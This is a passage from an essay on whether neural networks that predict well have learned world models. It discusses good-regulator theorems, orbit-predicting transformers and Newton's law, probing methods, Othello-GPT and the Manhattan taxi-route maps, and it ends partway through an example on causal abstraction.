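The cybernetics researchers Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove that successful control requires a model in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together determine the outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, which means they minimize its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of these regulators always respond to the same state in the same way.

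Suppose a regulator responds to the same state in different ways, sometimes producing outcome 1 and sometimes outcome 2. It could make outcomes more predictable by always producing, in that state, whichever outcome is more common overall. So a best regulator never produces two different outcomes from the same state. If several responses to a state lead to the same outcome, we can keep one and drop the others. This leaves a fixed rule that assigns one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby called any regulator with such a rule a model of the system.

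However, the rule can assign the same response to every state. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather as long as its door is shut, the best regulator always keeps the door shut. It counts as a model of the weather even though it ignores the weather. It is as trivial as the model with one state that leads to itself. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes this objection and adds that a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F would count as good. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. For reasons like this, Li and colleagues don't expect the theorem to be of much direct use for neural networks.

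*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives conditions under which a regulator needs a model. Suppose you look at the sky in the morning and write yourself a note. Later, without seeing the sky again, you find out what you have to decide. If the only possible decision is whether to take an umbrella, a note of yes or no is enough. But if someone may offer you a bet on rain at any odds, you need to have recorded the probability of rain. If you wrote the same note for a 30% chance as for a 40% chance, you would choose wrongly on one of those mornings when offered a bet worth taking only above 35%. The shortest note that works for every bet contains only the probability.

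Wentworth proves this for any system, provided the later decisions are sufficiently varied. A regulator that faces only one decision may need to remember very little. The proof also assumes perfect decisions and no wasted memory, and trained networks don't meet either assumption.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that we can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, though another interpretation with a simpler model may make more sense. The theorem doesn't show that the regulator contains a separate part that does the modelling.

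### Agents that cope with almost any change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a result about causes. They consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis or a bet, which does not affect the environment. Someone changes the environment by intervening on one or more of its variables and tells the agent what changed. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment.

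If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, and after every random mixture of changes, we can work out from its decisions which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. This covers all the variables that affect how well the decision turns out. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, our estimates are slightly wrong and we may miss some weak causes.

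The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its bet. Suppose the agent bets on whether a lamp will be on. We tell it that we will turn on the switch with probability q and otherwise unscrew the bulb. If turning on the switch lights the lamp with probability p, the lamp will be on with probability qp, so a good agent bets on "on" once qp is more than a half. If it starts to do so when q reaches 0.625, p must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. We have learned how strongly the switch affects the lamp from the agent's bets, without looking inside the agent or at the lamp.

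Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that anyone with the causal model could work out good decisions after all these changes. But the original theorem applies only to agents that succeed after interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones they can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to reveal less of the causal structure.

### Agents that can reach many goals

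The second theorem concerns agents that act in an environment over many steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can see and can reach from any other state. The probabilities of moving between states never change. We can give the agent any goal made up of at most n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices alone, we can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

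√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.30 for goals of up to 5 steps and 0.06 for goals of up to 101 steps.

The proof again relies on finding where a choice switches. Suppose a robot will throw a ball at a hoop ten times. With its first move, it must commit to one of two goals: scoring at most r times or scoring more than r times. When r is small, a good robot commits to scoring more than r times. As we raise r, it eventually switches to the other goal. If it switches at r = 8, its chance of scoring on each throw is between about 74% and 84%. More throws would narrow the range.

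Richens and colleagues proved that we can't recover even a rough model of the environment from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate goals. To choose the best next move, such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to them. The recovered model's average error still fell at about the rate the theorem would suggest as the agents learned to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that agents can only partly observe.

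The word "contain" in these titles is easy to misread. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices carry enough information to reconstruct the environment, but they don't claim that the agent uses a model to plan. A table listing a good action for every goal and situation would also pass their test. Poldrack's argument rules out this case in practice, because a real agent couldn't store so large a table and must have compressed it somehow. But neither argument guarantees that the compressed version has internal states whose relations mirror those of the environment.

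An agent can also reach every goal without knowing all the causes. If two things always change at the same moment, the agent needs to know how often they change together but not which one causes the other. It would need to know which is the cause if it had to cope with someone intervening on one of them. In this respect, coping with new environments takes more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

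### What this means for AlphaFold and GraphCast

Most models that scientists use for prediction don't have goals. Richens and colleagues define a world model as anything that gives roughly the right probabilities for the next state. GraphCast comes close to this by design, because its output is the next state of the atmosphere. Their theorem shows how to get a good predictor from an agent's behaviour, but GraphCast is already a predictor. This leaves open whether its internal states mirror the weather.

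Richens and Everitt's theorem is more relevant to these models because it can treat a prediction as a decision. But it requires success after changes to any relevant variable, which is much broader success than the models have achieved. AlphaFold 3, for example, often failed when Masters and colleagues altered a few amino acids, so its accuracy on natural proteins is not enough for the theorem to apply.

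Ordinary training data may not even make such broad success possible. If we know only how often two genes are active together, we usually can't tell which of them, if either, controls the other. Richens and Everitt point out that in such cases no method could guarantee good predictions after every intervention without further data or assumptions. So for most scientific models, we can't infer the inner mathematics from success and have to look for it directly. This is easiest when we already know the law the model should have found, as we do for planetary orbits.

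## Did a network trained on planetary orbits learn Newton's law?

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler discovered that each planet moves around the Sun in an ellipse, with the Sun at one of its two focal points. He also found that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. In 1687 Isaac Newton explained both facts with a force. Two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, attract each other with the force

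F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Each body's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass.

For a single planet and its star, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force give the same positions, so a network that predicts these orbits well could have learned Kepler's laws, Newton's law or something else. Newton's law also covers problems that Kepler's laws don't, such as how planets pull on one another. Physicists know the true law here, so researchers can check whether the network learned it.

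### Two ways to predict a planet

Kepler's way is to fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue along it. If the Sun is at the origin, every point (x, y) on the ellipse satisfies

r = p − ax − by

where r is the distance from the Sun, and p, a and b determine the ellipse's size, shape and direction. With three unknowns, three exact positions are enough to find the ellipse. More positions help if the measurements contain errors.

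Newton's way needs only the last two positions, as long as we know how strongly the star pulls. If h is the time between positions, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + h² × acceleration

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 at speed 1, and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. It is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.980, −0.199). If nothing pulled on it, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull gives it an acceleration of 1 towards the centre, which moves it 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 inwards, to (0.980, 0.199). This matches the planet's true next position to three decimal places.

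### A transformer trained on 10 million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets, and the training data listed their positions at intervals of a week or six months. The researchers rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, so that the network could predict the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word.

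The network predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems very accurately. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (an R² above 0.9999). Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of what we would get by assuming the planet hadn't moved.

### The inductive bias probe

To find out whether this success came from Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues looked at how the network learned new tasks. Its guesses after only a few examples reveal its inductive bias. In Newton's theory, the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities form the state that determines what happens next. A network biased towards Newton's theory should easily learn other quantities that depend on this state in a simple way.

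A walker on a line of five positions illustrates the idea. The walks "right, right, left" and "right" end at the same place. Suppose we give each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, show the network some walks with the labels of their end points, and have it label other walks. We repeat this with many labellings. If the network tracks the walker's position, it will always give the same label to two walks that end at the same place, and it will give different labels about half the time to two walks that end at different places. We need both checks because a network that gave every walk the same label would pass the first.

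Vafa and colleagues scored this test from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). Their transformer's top prediction for the next step was always legal, but it scored 0.48 on treating identical positions alike and 0.68 on telling different positions apart.

For the planets, the probe works as follows:

1. The researchers make 100 small data sets. Each pairs 100 points on orbits with numbers calculated from the state at those points, using a different weighted sum for each data set.
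2. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each data set, which means training it further on the new task.
3. All 100 copies make predictions for the same new orbits.
4. For each pair of orbits, the researchers measure how similar the copies' predictions are.
5. They compare the result with an "oracle", a simple model that gets the state itself as input and learns from the same data sets.

A network biased towards Newton's theory would treat two orbits as similar whenever the oracle did. This network often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state. Networks trained on the board game Othello also did poorly on the probe.

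### Five samples and five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict force. They gave it 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on a larger set of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, to its predictions. Five samples of the predictions produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). Three of the five don't include distance. When the predictions came from an oracle instead, the same method found Newton's law in all five samples.

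The oracle had an advantage because its input included the masses. A heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same orbit, so you can't work out a planet's mass, or the force on it, from its orbit alone. But the missing masses don't explain most of the failure. The researchers gave the network two true forces from each test orbit, which is enough to work out the missing constant. For our own solar system, they rescaled the forces on each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other. In the formula for this network, the force fell exponentially with distance, which is also wrong.

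Three leading language models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did poorly on a similar task. Each received a planet's positions and ten true forces, and had to predict the remaining forces. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they weren't told that the numbers were forces. So they failed to recognise where the law applied, which is different from not having learned it.

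### Ellipses from a long context and forces from a short one

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the transformer's failure to the bins. At the start of training, each bin has its own random list of 768 numbers. Neighbouring bins have no more in common than distant ones, so the network has to learn from examples which bins are next to each other. After training, the best weighted sum of a bin's numbers recovered its position with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps.

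A network with a poor map of space would have trouble calculating a force that depends on distance. The map may be better than this result suggests, since the network could hardly have predicted positions so well unless some part of it distinguished nearby bins. But narrow bins make the map harder to learn. In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

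They then gave their own, smaller networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. In long forecasts, small errors then grew until the planet fell into the star or flew away, because each prediction became part of the input for the next. The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted better than networks with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

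Finally, they varied the context, the number of past positions available to the network. They used simple probes to look for the forces and for numbers that describe the ellipse, such as its length and width.

| Past positions in the context | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues call the long-context network Keplerian and the short-context network Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted better, probably because it can average out errors over many positions. In our example of a planet on a circle, an error of 0.01 in the previous position changes the estimated velocity by 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. For a body moving in a straight line, that velocity error would put the predicted position off by 0.5 after 50 steps.

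The two networks differ less than their names suggest. Each contains a good deal of information about the other's quantities, and the probes show only which quantities can be read out as a weighted sum. The star's pull was also the same in every simulated system, so the Newtonian network could not learn how the force depends on the star's mass.

A summary of the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* describes the changes as a few simple assumptions that contain little direct knowledge of specific laws. This is fair for the continuous coordinates and the noise, but less so for the context of two positions. In Newton's theory a force changes a body's velocity, and it takes at least two positions to calculate a velocity. If forces determined velocity directly, as Aristotle roughly thought, one position would be enough. The researchers chose two because they knew what kind of law they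 wanted the network to find.

### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it is meant to measure

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to the inductive bias probe itself. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so a bad result might mean that the test removed physics the network had already learned. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a simple readout, a weighted sum of the unchanged network's internal states. The table shows how well each method's estimates of the force correlated with the true force in 50 tests under new conditions.

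| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Simple readout of the input positions | 0.45 |
| Simple readout of the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning mostly changed the deeper layers. Afterwards, the planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from the internal states, while its mass was as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. The simple readout was also inaccurate for some planets, with a correlation of only about 0.4 for Venus and forces of the wrong size for Uranus.

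This is good evidence that the unchanged network contained more information about forces than the inductive bias probe suggested, but much weaker evidence that it had learned Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, which is lower than the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found in their Keplerian network. We might therefore expect this result from a network that fits ellipses.

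The formulas are also less impressive than the correlation. Internò and colleagues report that symbolic regression recovered the inverse-square law from the readout. But their best formula is 0.1/r² plus an extra sine term, and the inverse-square term lacks the masses that appear in Newton's law. Their simplest formula is 1/(1/r + 1.16), which makes the force grow with distance.

They ran control experiments with networks that predict the motion of gases in three simulations, using the same kind of readout to estimate the gas's internal energy. The most useful control was a supernova, which the networks predicted badly. The readout had a typical error of 140%, correctly indicating that they had learned little. Fine-tuning a whole network reduced the error to 18%, a result that on its own would have suggested that the original network had captured the physics. Fine-tuning can therefore make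 a network look better than it was, as well as worse.

In the other two simulations, a turbulent layer of gas and the outer part of a red supergiant star, fine-tuning the whole network did only slightly worse than the readout. The evidence for the claim that fine-tuning destroys physical knowledge therefore comes mainly from the orbits.

For the turbulent layer, symbolic regression gave the energy as 1.48 times the pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5. However, pressure was one of the network's inputs, so summing it over all points and multiplying by 1.5 would give the current energy without the network. The researchers also tested a readout of the raw inputs, which did badly. But that readout had a separate weight for every point, while the readout of the network used the same weights everywhere. The result therefore doesn't clearly meet Li and colleagues' condition that an equally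 simple probe must fail on the input.

Internò and colleagues ask what information the network contains, whereas Vafa and colleagues ask what it relies on when it learns a new task. A network could contain a rough version of the force and still not use it to learn the task.

### Physical knowledge and better forecasts

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tried to add some physics by training a similar transformer to estimate each planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. Angular momentum stays constant along an orbit, which is equivalent to Kepler's equal-areas rule. Over five training runs, the added task cut the average squared error in long forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 (in squared units of the Earth's distance from the Sun).

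It is less clear that the physics was responsible. As a control, the researchers trained networks on a quantity that changes along the orbit. The networks trained on angular momentum had a much lower average error than the control networks, but beat them in only three of the five runs.

More accurate forecasts also didn't always obey the physics better. In the main comparison, a network designed to use the distances and relative motion between bodies had the smallest errors in position, but its forecasts conserved angular momentum less well than those of several less accurate networks. When Christou and colleagues fine-tuned their networks to predict forces, even the best one predicted the directions poorly. The cosine of the angle between its predicted force and the true force averaged 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary transformer. A prediction that was always 57 degrees off would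 also average about 0.54.

### A network with Newton's laws of motion built in

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had already recovered the law of gravitation from a network with a very different design. They used 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. For each pair of bodies, a small network takes their relative position and computes an arrow that serves as a force on one of them. The program assigns the opposite arrow to the other body. It then adds up all the arrows for each body and divides the sum by an adjustable number for that body to predict its acceleration.

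This design contains two of Newton's laws of motion. The opposite arrows express his third law, that every force has an equal and opposite reaction. Dividing by the adjustable number expresses his second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass, so the number represents the mass. The design doesn't specify how the force depends on distance or mass.

Once the network was trained, Lemos and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the arrows, and the best of more than a hundred million candidate formulas was Newton's law of gravitation. The network's estimates of the masses were off by about 9% on average. When the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The masses of Mercury and Venus remained uncertain because these planets have no moons and hardly affect the motion of other bodies.

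The formula also predicted better than the network it came from. The network's simulated orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months, while the formula with the refitted masses was as accurate over three years as Newton's law with the true masses.

Lemos and colleagues say this was possible only because of the built-in assumptions. Their network had no past positions to fit an ellipse to, so any successful solution had to take the form of forces between pairs of bodies, and the data determined which force. The network discovered the law of gravitation but not the laws of motion.

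This supports Kieval's view that a network is more likely to have found real structure if suitable theory is built into it. But *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) warns that physics imposed too rigidly can hide the effect researchers hope to find. A network built to obey Newton's laws of motion, for example, can't reveal that they fail at very high speeds.

Researchers can also find the law without first writing down the complete equation of motion. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) recovered the inverse-square law piece by piece from the orbits of 308 asteroids. The law held for 31 asteroids not used in the fitting, and the estimated strength of the Sun's pull was within about 0.06% of the accepted value.

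### Ellipses are real structure too

Posner and colleagues cite the orbit experiments as showing that networks can predict trajectories accurately without internalising Newtonian mechanics. That is a reasonable summary, but such networks may still have learned something real, such as the nearly elliptical shape of planetary orbits.

The training data also did little to make the transformer learn anything more. Vafa and colleagues' main simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse. A network could have predicted all of them exactly without using forces.

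Some data fit more than one force law. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) gives the example of a planet on a circular orbit. Gravity weakens with distance and the pull of a spring strengthens, but on a circle the distance never changes, so a suitable spring would produce exactly the same motion. Two circular orbits of different sizes would be enough to tell the two forces apart. Under gravity, a planet four times as far from its star takes eight times as long to complete an orbit, whereas with identical springs both planets would take the same time.

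For one planet and a star of known mass, Kepler's and Newton's descriptions are interchangeable. We can calculate the ellipse and the planet's place on it from the planet's position and velocity, and vice versa. We can also use either description to calculate how the planet's state changes from one moment to the next. Each therefore gives a complete, structure-preserving map of this target.

Newton's law and a fitted ellipse can give different predictions when we ask about more than one undisturbed orbit. Suppose the star's mass suddenly doubles while the planet is moving in a circle around it. By Newton's law, the planet will swing inwards to a third of its original distance. Someone who fits an ellipse to its past positions will predict that it continues around the old circle.

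The Newtonian network in Liu and colleagues' experiment would probably fail here too. All its training data came from stars with the same pull, and two positions show how fast the planet is moving but not how strongly the star is pulling. A third position would show the pull through how much the path bends. So even this network has learned only an inverse-square force for one kind of star, rather than the full law of gravitation.

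Newton's law is also an approximation. It gets the slow turning of Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, and general relativity corrects the error. If a network that learned ellipses has failed to learn "the real law", then so has a network that learned Newton's law. We therefore have to say what we want the network to learn and what we want to use it for. Ellipses are enough to predict where a lone planet will be next year, but predicting the path of a spacecraft that flies past Jupiter requires forces.

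*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes a deep-learning model of Mars's orbit with built-in assumptions like Kepler's. It says the model captures the geometry of the orbit, but that the model's target is the regularities in the observed positions, not planetary motion in general.

### What the four positions can claim

Defenders of the no-miracles argument can cite the Keplerian network, which predicted better than the Newtonian one and contained almost perfect information about the ellipses. They expect successful predictions to come from this kind of accurate internal state. But they couldn't have told from the predictions alone whether the network contained ellipses or forces, so the argument supports only the general claim that the network had got something right.

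Structural realists have a natural explanation for why ellipses count as real structure. Kepler's ellipses survive in Newton's theory as a very good approximation, much as Fresnel's equations survived in Maxwell's. Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of a lone planet are interchangeable, so structural realists have to decide which network captured the real structure only when planets pull on one another. These experiments with transformers provide little evidence about that case.

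Those who think success shows only a useful fit can point to the effect of the context. The network with the clearer forces predicted less accurately, so a researcher choosing between the two by accuracy alone would have rejected the more Newtonian one. Even so, van Fraassen could accept that the other network had captured an actual regularity, since we can observe that planets follow ellipses.

The experiments fit best with the view that success needs independent evidence about the target. Lemos and colleagues could trust the laws of motion they built in because physicists had tested them for centuries. The other researchers also used what they already knew to choose what to look for and to judge what they found. Someone who didn't know Newton's laws would have had no reason to cut the context to two positions or to look for forces in the resulting network.

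## Does the network use the structure, or can we only read it there?

Probes found information about ellipses and forces inside the networks that predict planetary orbits. But the networks may not use it for their predictions, and a powerful enough probe may do most of the calculation itself.

### Probes that learn the answer themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much probes can learn on their own. They used ELMo, a language model that turns each word in a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its list, with 45 possible labels.

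They then invented a control task that gives each word one of the same 45 labels at random. A word keeps its label wherever it appears, so "cat" might always be 17 and "ran" always 3. ELMo's training had nothing to do with these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

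| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any labels, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. The weighted sum does nearly as well on parts of speech and can memorise much less.

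*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, nevertheless takes high selectivity to indicate that the internal states encode the property. High selectivity doesn't seem to be enough to show this, because a simple probe might rely on word endings such as "-ly", which help identify many parts of speech but none of the random labels.

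Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, addresses this by comparing each probe with a floor, the score we could get from a few simple facts about the input. The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the whole input. The probe's result is then the share of the gap that it covers:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One of Garg's examples is a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who read the coordinates of places from the internal states of Llama 2. For places around the world, predicting coordinates from only the letters in the name gives an R² of 0.61, and the published probes did much better. For places in New York City, the letters give 0.33, while the published probes scored 0.22 on a small version of the model and 0.36 on a large one. Many of the New York names contain a borough or a street number, so the probes may have found only that information.

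### A network trained on lists of Othello moves

The best-known test of whether a network uses what a probe can read involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but we have to follow every colour change to know which colour each disc is.

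In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F4 or C5, with no boards, no rules and no information about which squares are next to each other. In new games, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

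Othello-GPT hadn't simply memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on games that weren't in its training data.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes that used a weighted sum were wrong at least 20% of the time, only slightly better than on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time in the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. If this probe had worked out the board by itself, we might expect it to do well on the untrained network too, since that network's states also contain information about the moves. But training may just have arranged this information in a way that made the probe's own calculation easier. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the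 same worry, that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board.

So Li and colleagues edited the network's internal states until the probe showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network finish its calculation. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal ones among them plus the legal ones that were missing. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on altered boards that no real game could reach.

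This is good evidence that the edited states affect the moves, though the edits were fairly extensive. When the researchers changed the states in one layer, the next layer could partly restore the original board, because it also used states they hadn't edited. They got the best results by repeating the edit in five layers.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why the weighted sum had failed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white.

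Suppose one internal number is 1 when a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. For a black disc, the number is 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. To get the disc's colour, we have to multiply the number by 1 or −1 depending on whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. But we can read directly from the number whether the disc is "mine" or "yours". With these labels, a weighted sum was right 99.6% of the time in the best layer.

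This also made editing much simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the internal states in each layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc instead, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

Garg's floor for Othello records who placed each disc but ignores all flips, and it gets 80% of the squares right. The weighted sum for black and white gets 74%, which is below the floor, so it covers (0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = −30% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. The weighted sum for mine and yours gets 99%, compared with a floor of 81% for that version of the task, and covers 92% of the gap. The internal states therefore contain the result of the flips, which is the difficult part of keeping track of an Othello board.

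Later studies support the finding that networks learn the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), one of them found readable boards even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello moves. The researchers matched the models' internal states to the right squares with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples. This makes it less likely that the board was only an artefact of how Li and colleagues trained their probes, but it isn't evidence that the networks use the board.

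*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares studying Othello-GPT to hearing legal moves called out during your game, then finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. You would probably conclude that the caller was using the seeds. You could check by swapping a seed and listening for a change in the next call. The edits to Othello-GPT were roughly this kind of test.

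### A board built from local rules

Othello-GPT seems to have more than one way of choosing moves, although the usual account is that it first works out the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the right legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the right board. The network may not need the whole board by then, because any square that is still empty becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. But editing the network's representation of the board late in the game cut the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, which suggests that the network still uses the board.

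Othello-GPT also doesn't work out the board as a person would. A person can update the board after every move, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't make all those updates one after another. Researchers who examined the network's internals in 2024 found many local rules instead. One unit becomes active when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the internal board towards B4, C4 and D4 all belonging to that player. This is correct if the new disc has trapped the discs on B4 and C4, but the unit also becomes active in some cases where it hasn't, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

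The same researchers found 610 units that almost perfectly detect patterns making one particular move legal. They couldn't rule out that the network also contains a short general procedure, but their best guess was that it has only a large collection of such rules.

Othello-GPT's internal board changes from move to move much as the real board does. But in the game, each board follows from the previous one by a single rule that is the same everywhere, and researchers have so far found nothing in the network that corresponds to that rule.

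### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied their inductive bias probe to Othello, with boards in place of the walker's positions. As before, the first score measures whether a network treats two games alike when they have led to the same board, and the second measures whether it distinguishes between different boards. A perfect score is 1 on each.

| Transformer | Treats identical boards alike | Tells different boards apart |
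|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Training on Othello barely changed the first score and made the second worse. The trained network treated more pairs of different boards as the same.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that these were boards with the same legal moves. Two boards can differ in several discs and still allow the same next moves. All five kinds of network they tested were more likely to treat two different boards alike when those boards had the same legal moves. The researchers also trained a network to predict the board itself. It often got some discs wrong, but its incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one.

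Grouping boards this way doesn't preserve the structure of the game. Two boards may have the same legal moves now but different ones after the next turn, just as the "stop" state of our traffic light led sometimes to "stop" and sometimes to "go". A network that kept only the current legal moves would soon make mistakes. A transformer can avoid this because it has access to all the moves played so far at every step and can recompute what it needs.

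These results don't necessarily conflict with the editing experiments, which tested something different. Li and Nanda changed the internal board and saw the effect on the task the network was trained for. Vafa and colleagues tested what a network relies on when it learns a new task. It relied mostly on what the old task rewarded, which isn't surprising. The further training may also have damaged the internal board, as Internò and colleagues argued about the orbit network. Still, a person who had the board in mind could easily use it for a new task, such as working out which colour has more discs. The networks that scored worse on the two measures also did worse at tasks like this one.

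### Good directions from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues found a larger gap between performance and structure in an earlier paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They turned taxi rides in Manhattan into turn-by-turn directions and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks predicted a valid turn almost 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. The taxi's current location even seemed readable from their internal states.

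The researchers then reconstructed the street map that each network's directions implied. These maps looked little like Manhattan, and contained streets with physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. The networks' ability to find routes also broke down when the researchers added detours.

An imaginary game of Connect Four shows how valid next steps can be such poor evidence. The board has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and the players continue until it is full. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column, so a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

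A better test uses longer sequences. If two routes end at the same intersection, the network should allow the same directions after both. If they end at different intersections, some sequence of directions is possible from one but not the other, and the network should allow it only from the first. For systems of this kind, the Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that such a sequence exists, but it may be many steps long. Vafa and colleagues also applied both tests to Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on 20 million random games passed. The version that Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 championship games failed, although about 95% of its top predictions were legal.

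The taxi network is like the traffic light with two labels swapped. We can read the current state from it, but the relations between the states are wrong. A probe for the taxi's location would not reveal this, because it checks only one location at a time.

### Causal abstraction

The editing experiments change one fact at a time. Causal abstraction is a more general standard for whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. A network meets this standard if every change to a step of the algorithm has the same effect as a matching change inside the network.

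Suppose a network looks at two pairs of shapes, one on the left and one on the right, and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm for this checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and answers "yes" if the two results agree.

- For circle, circle, star, moon, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no".
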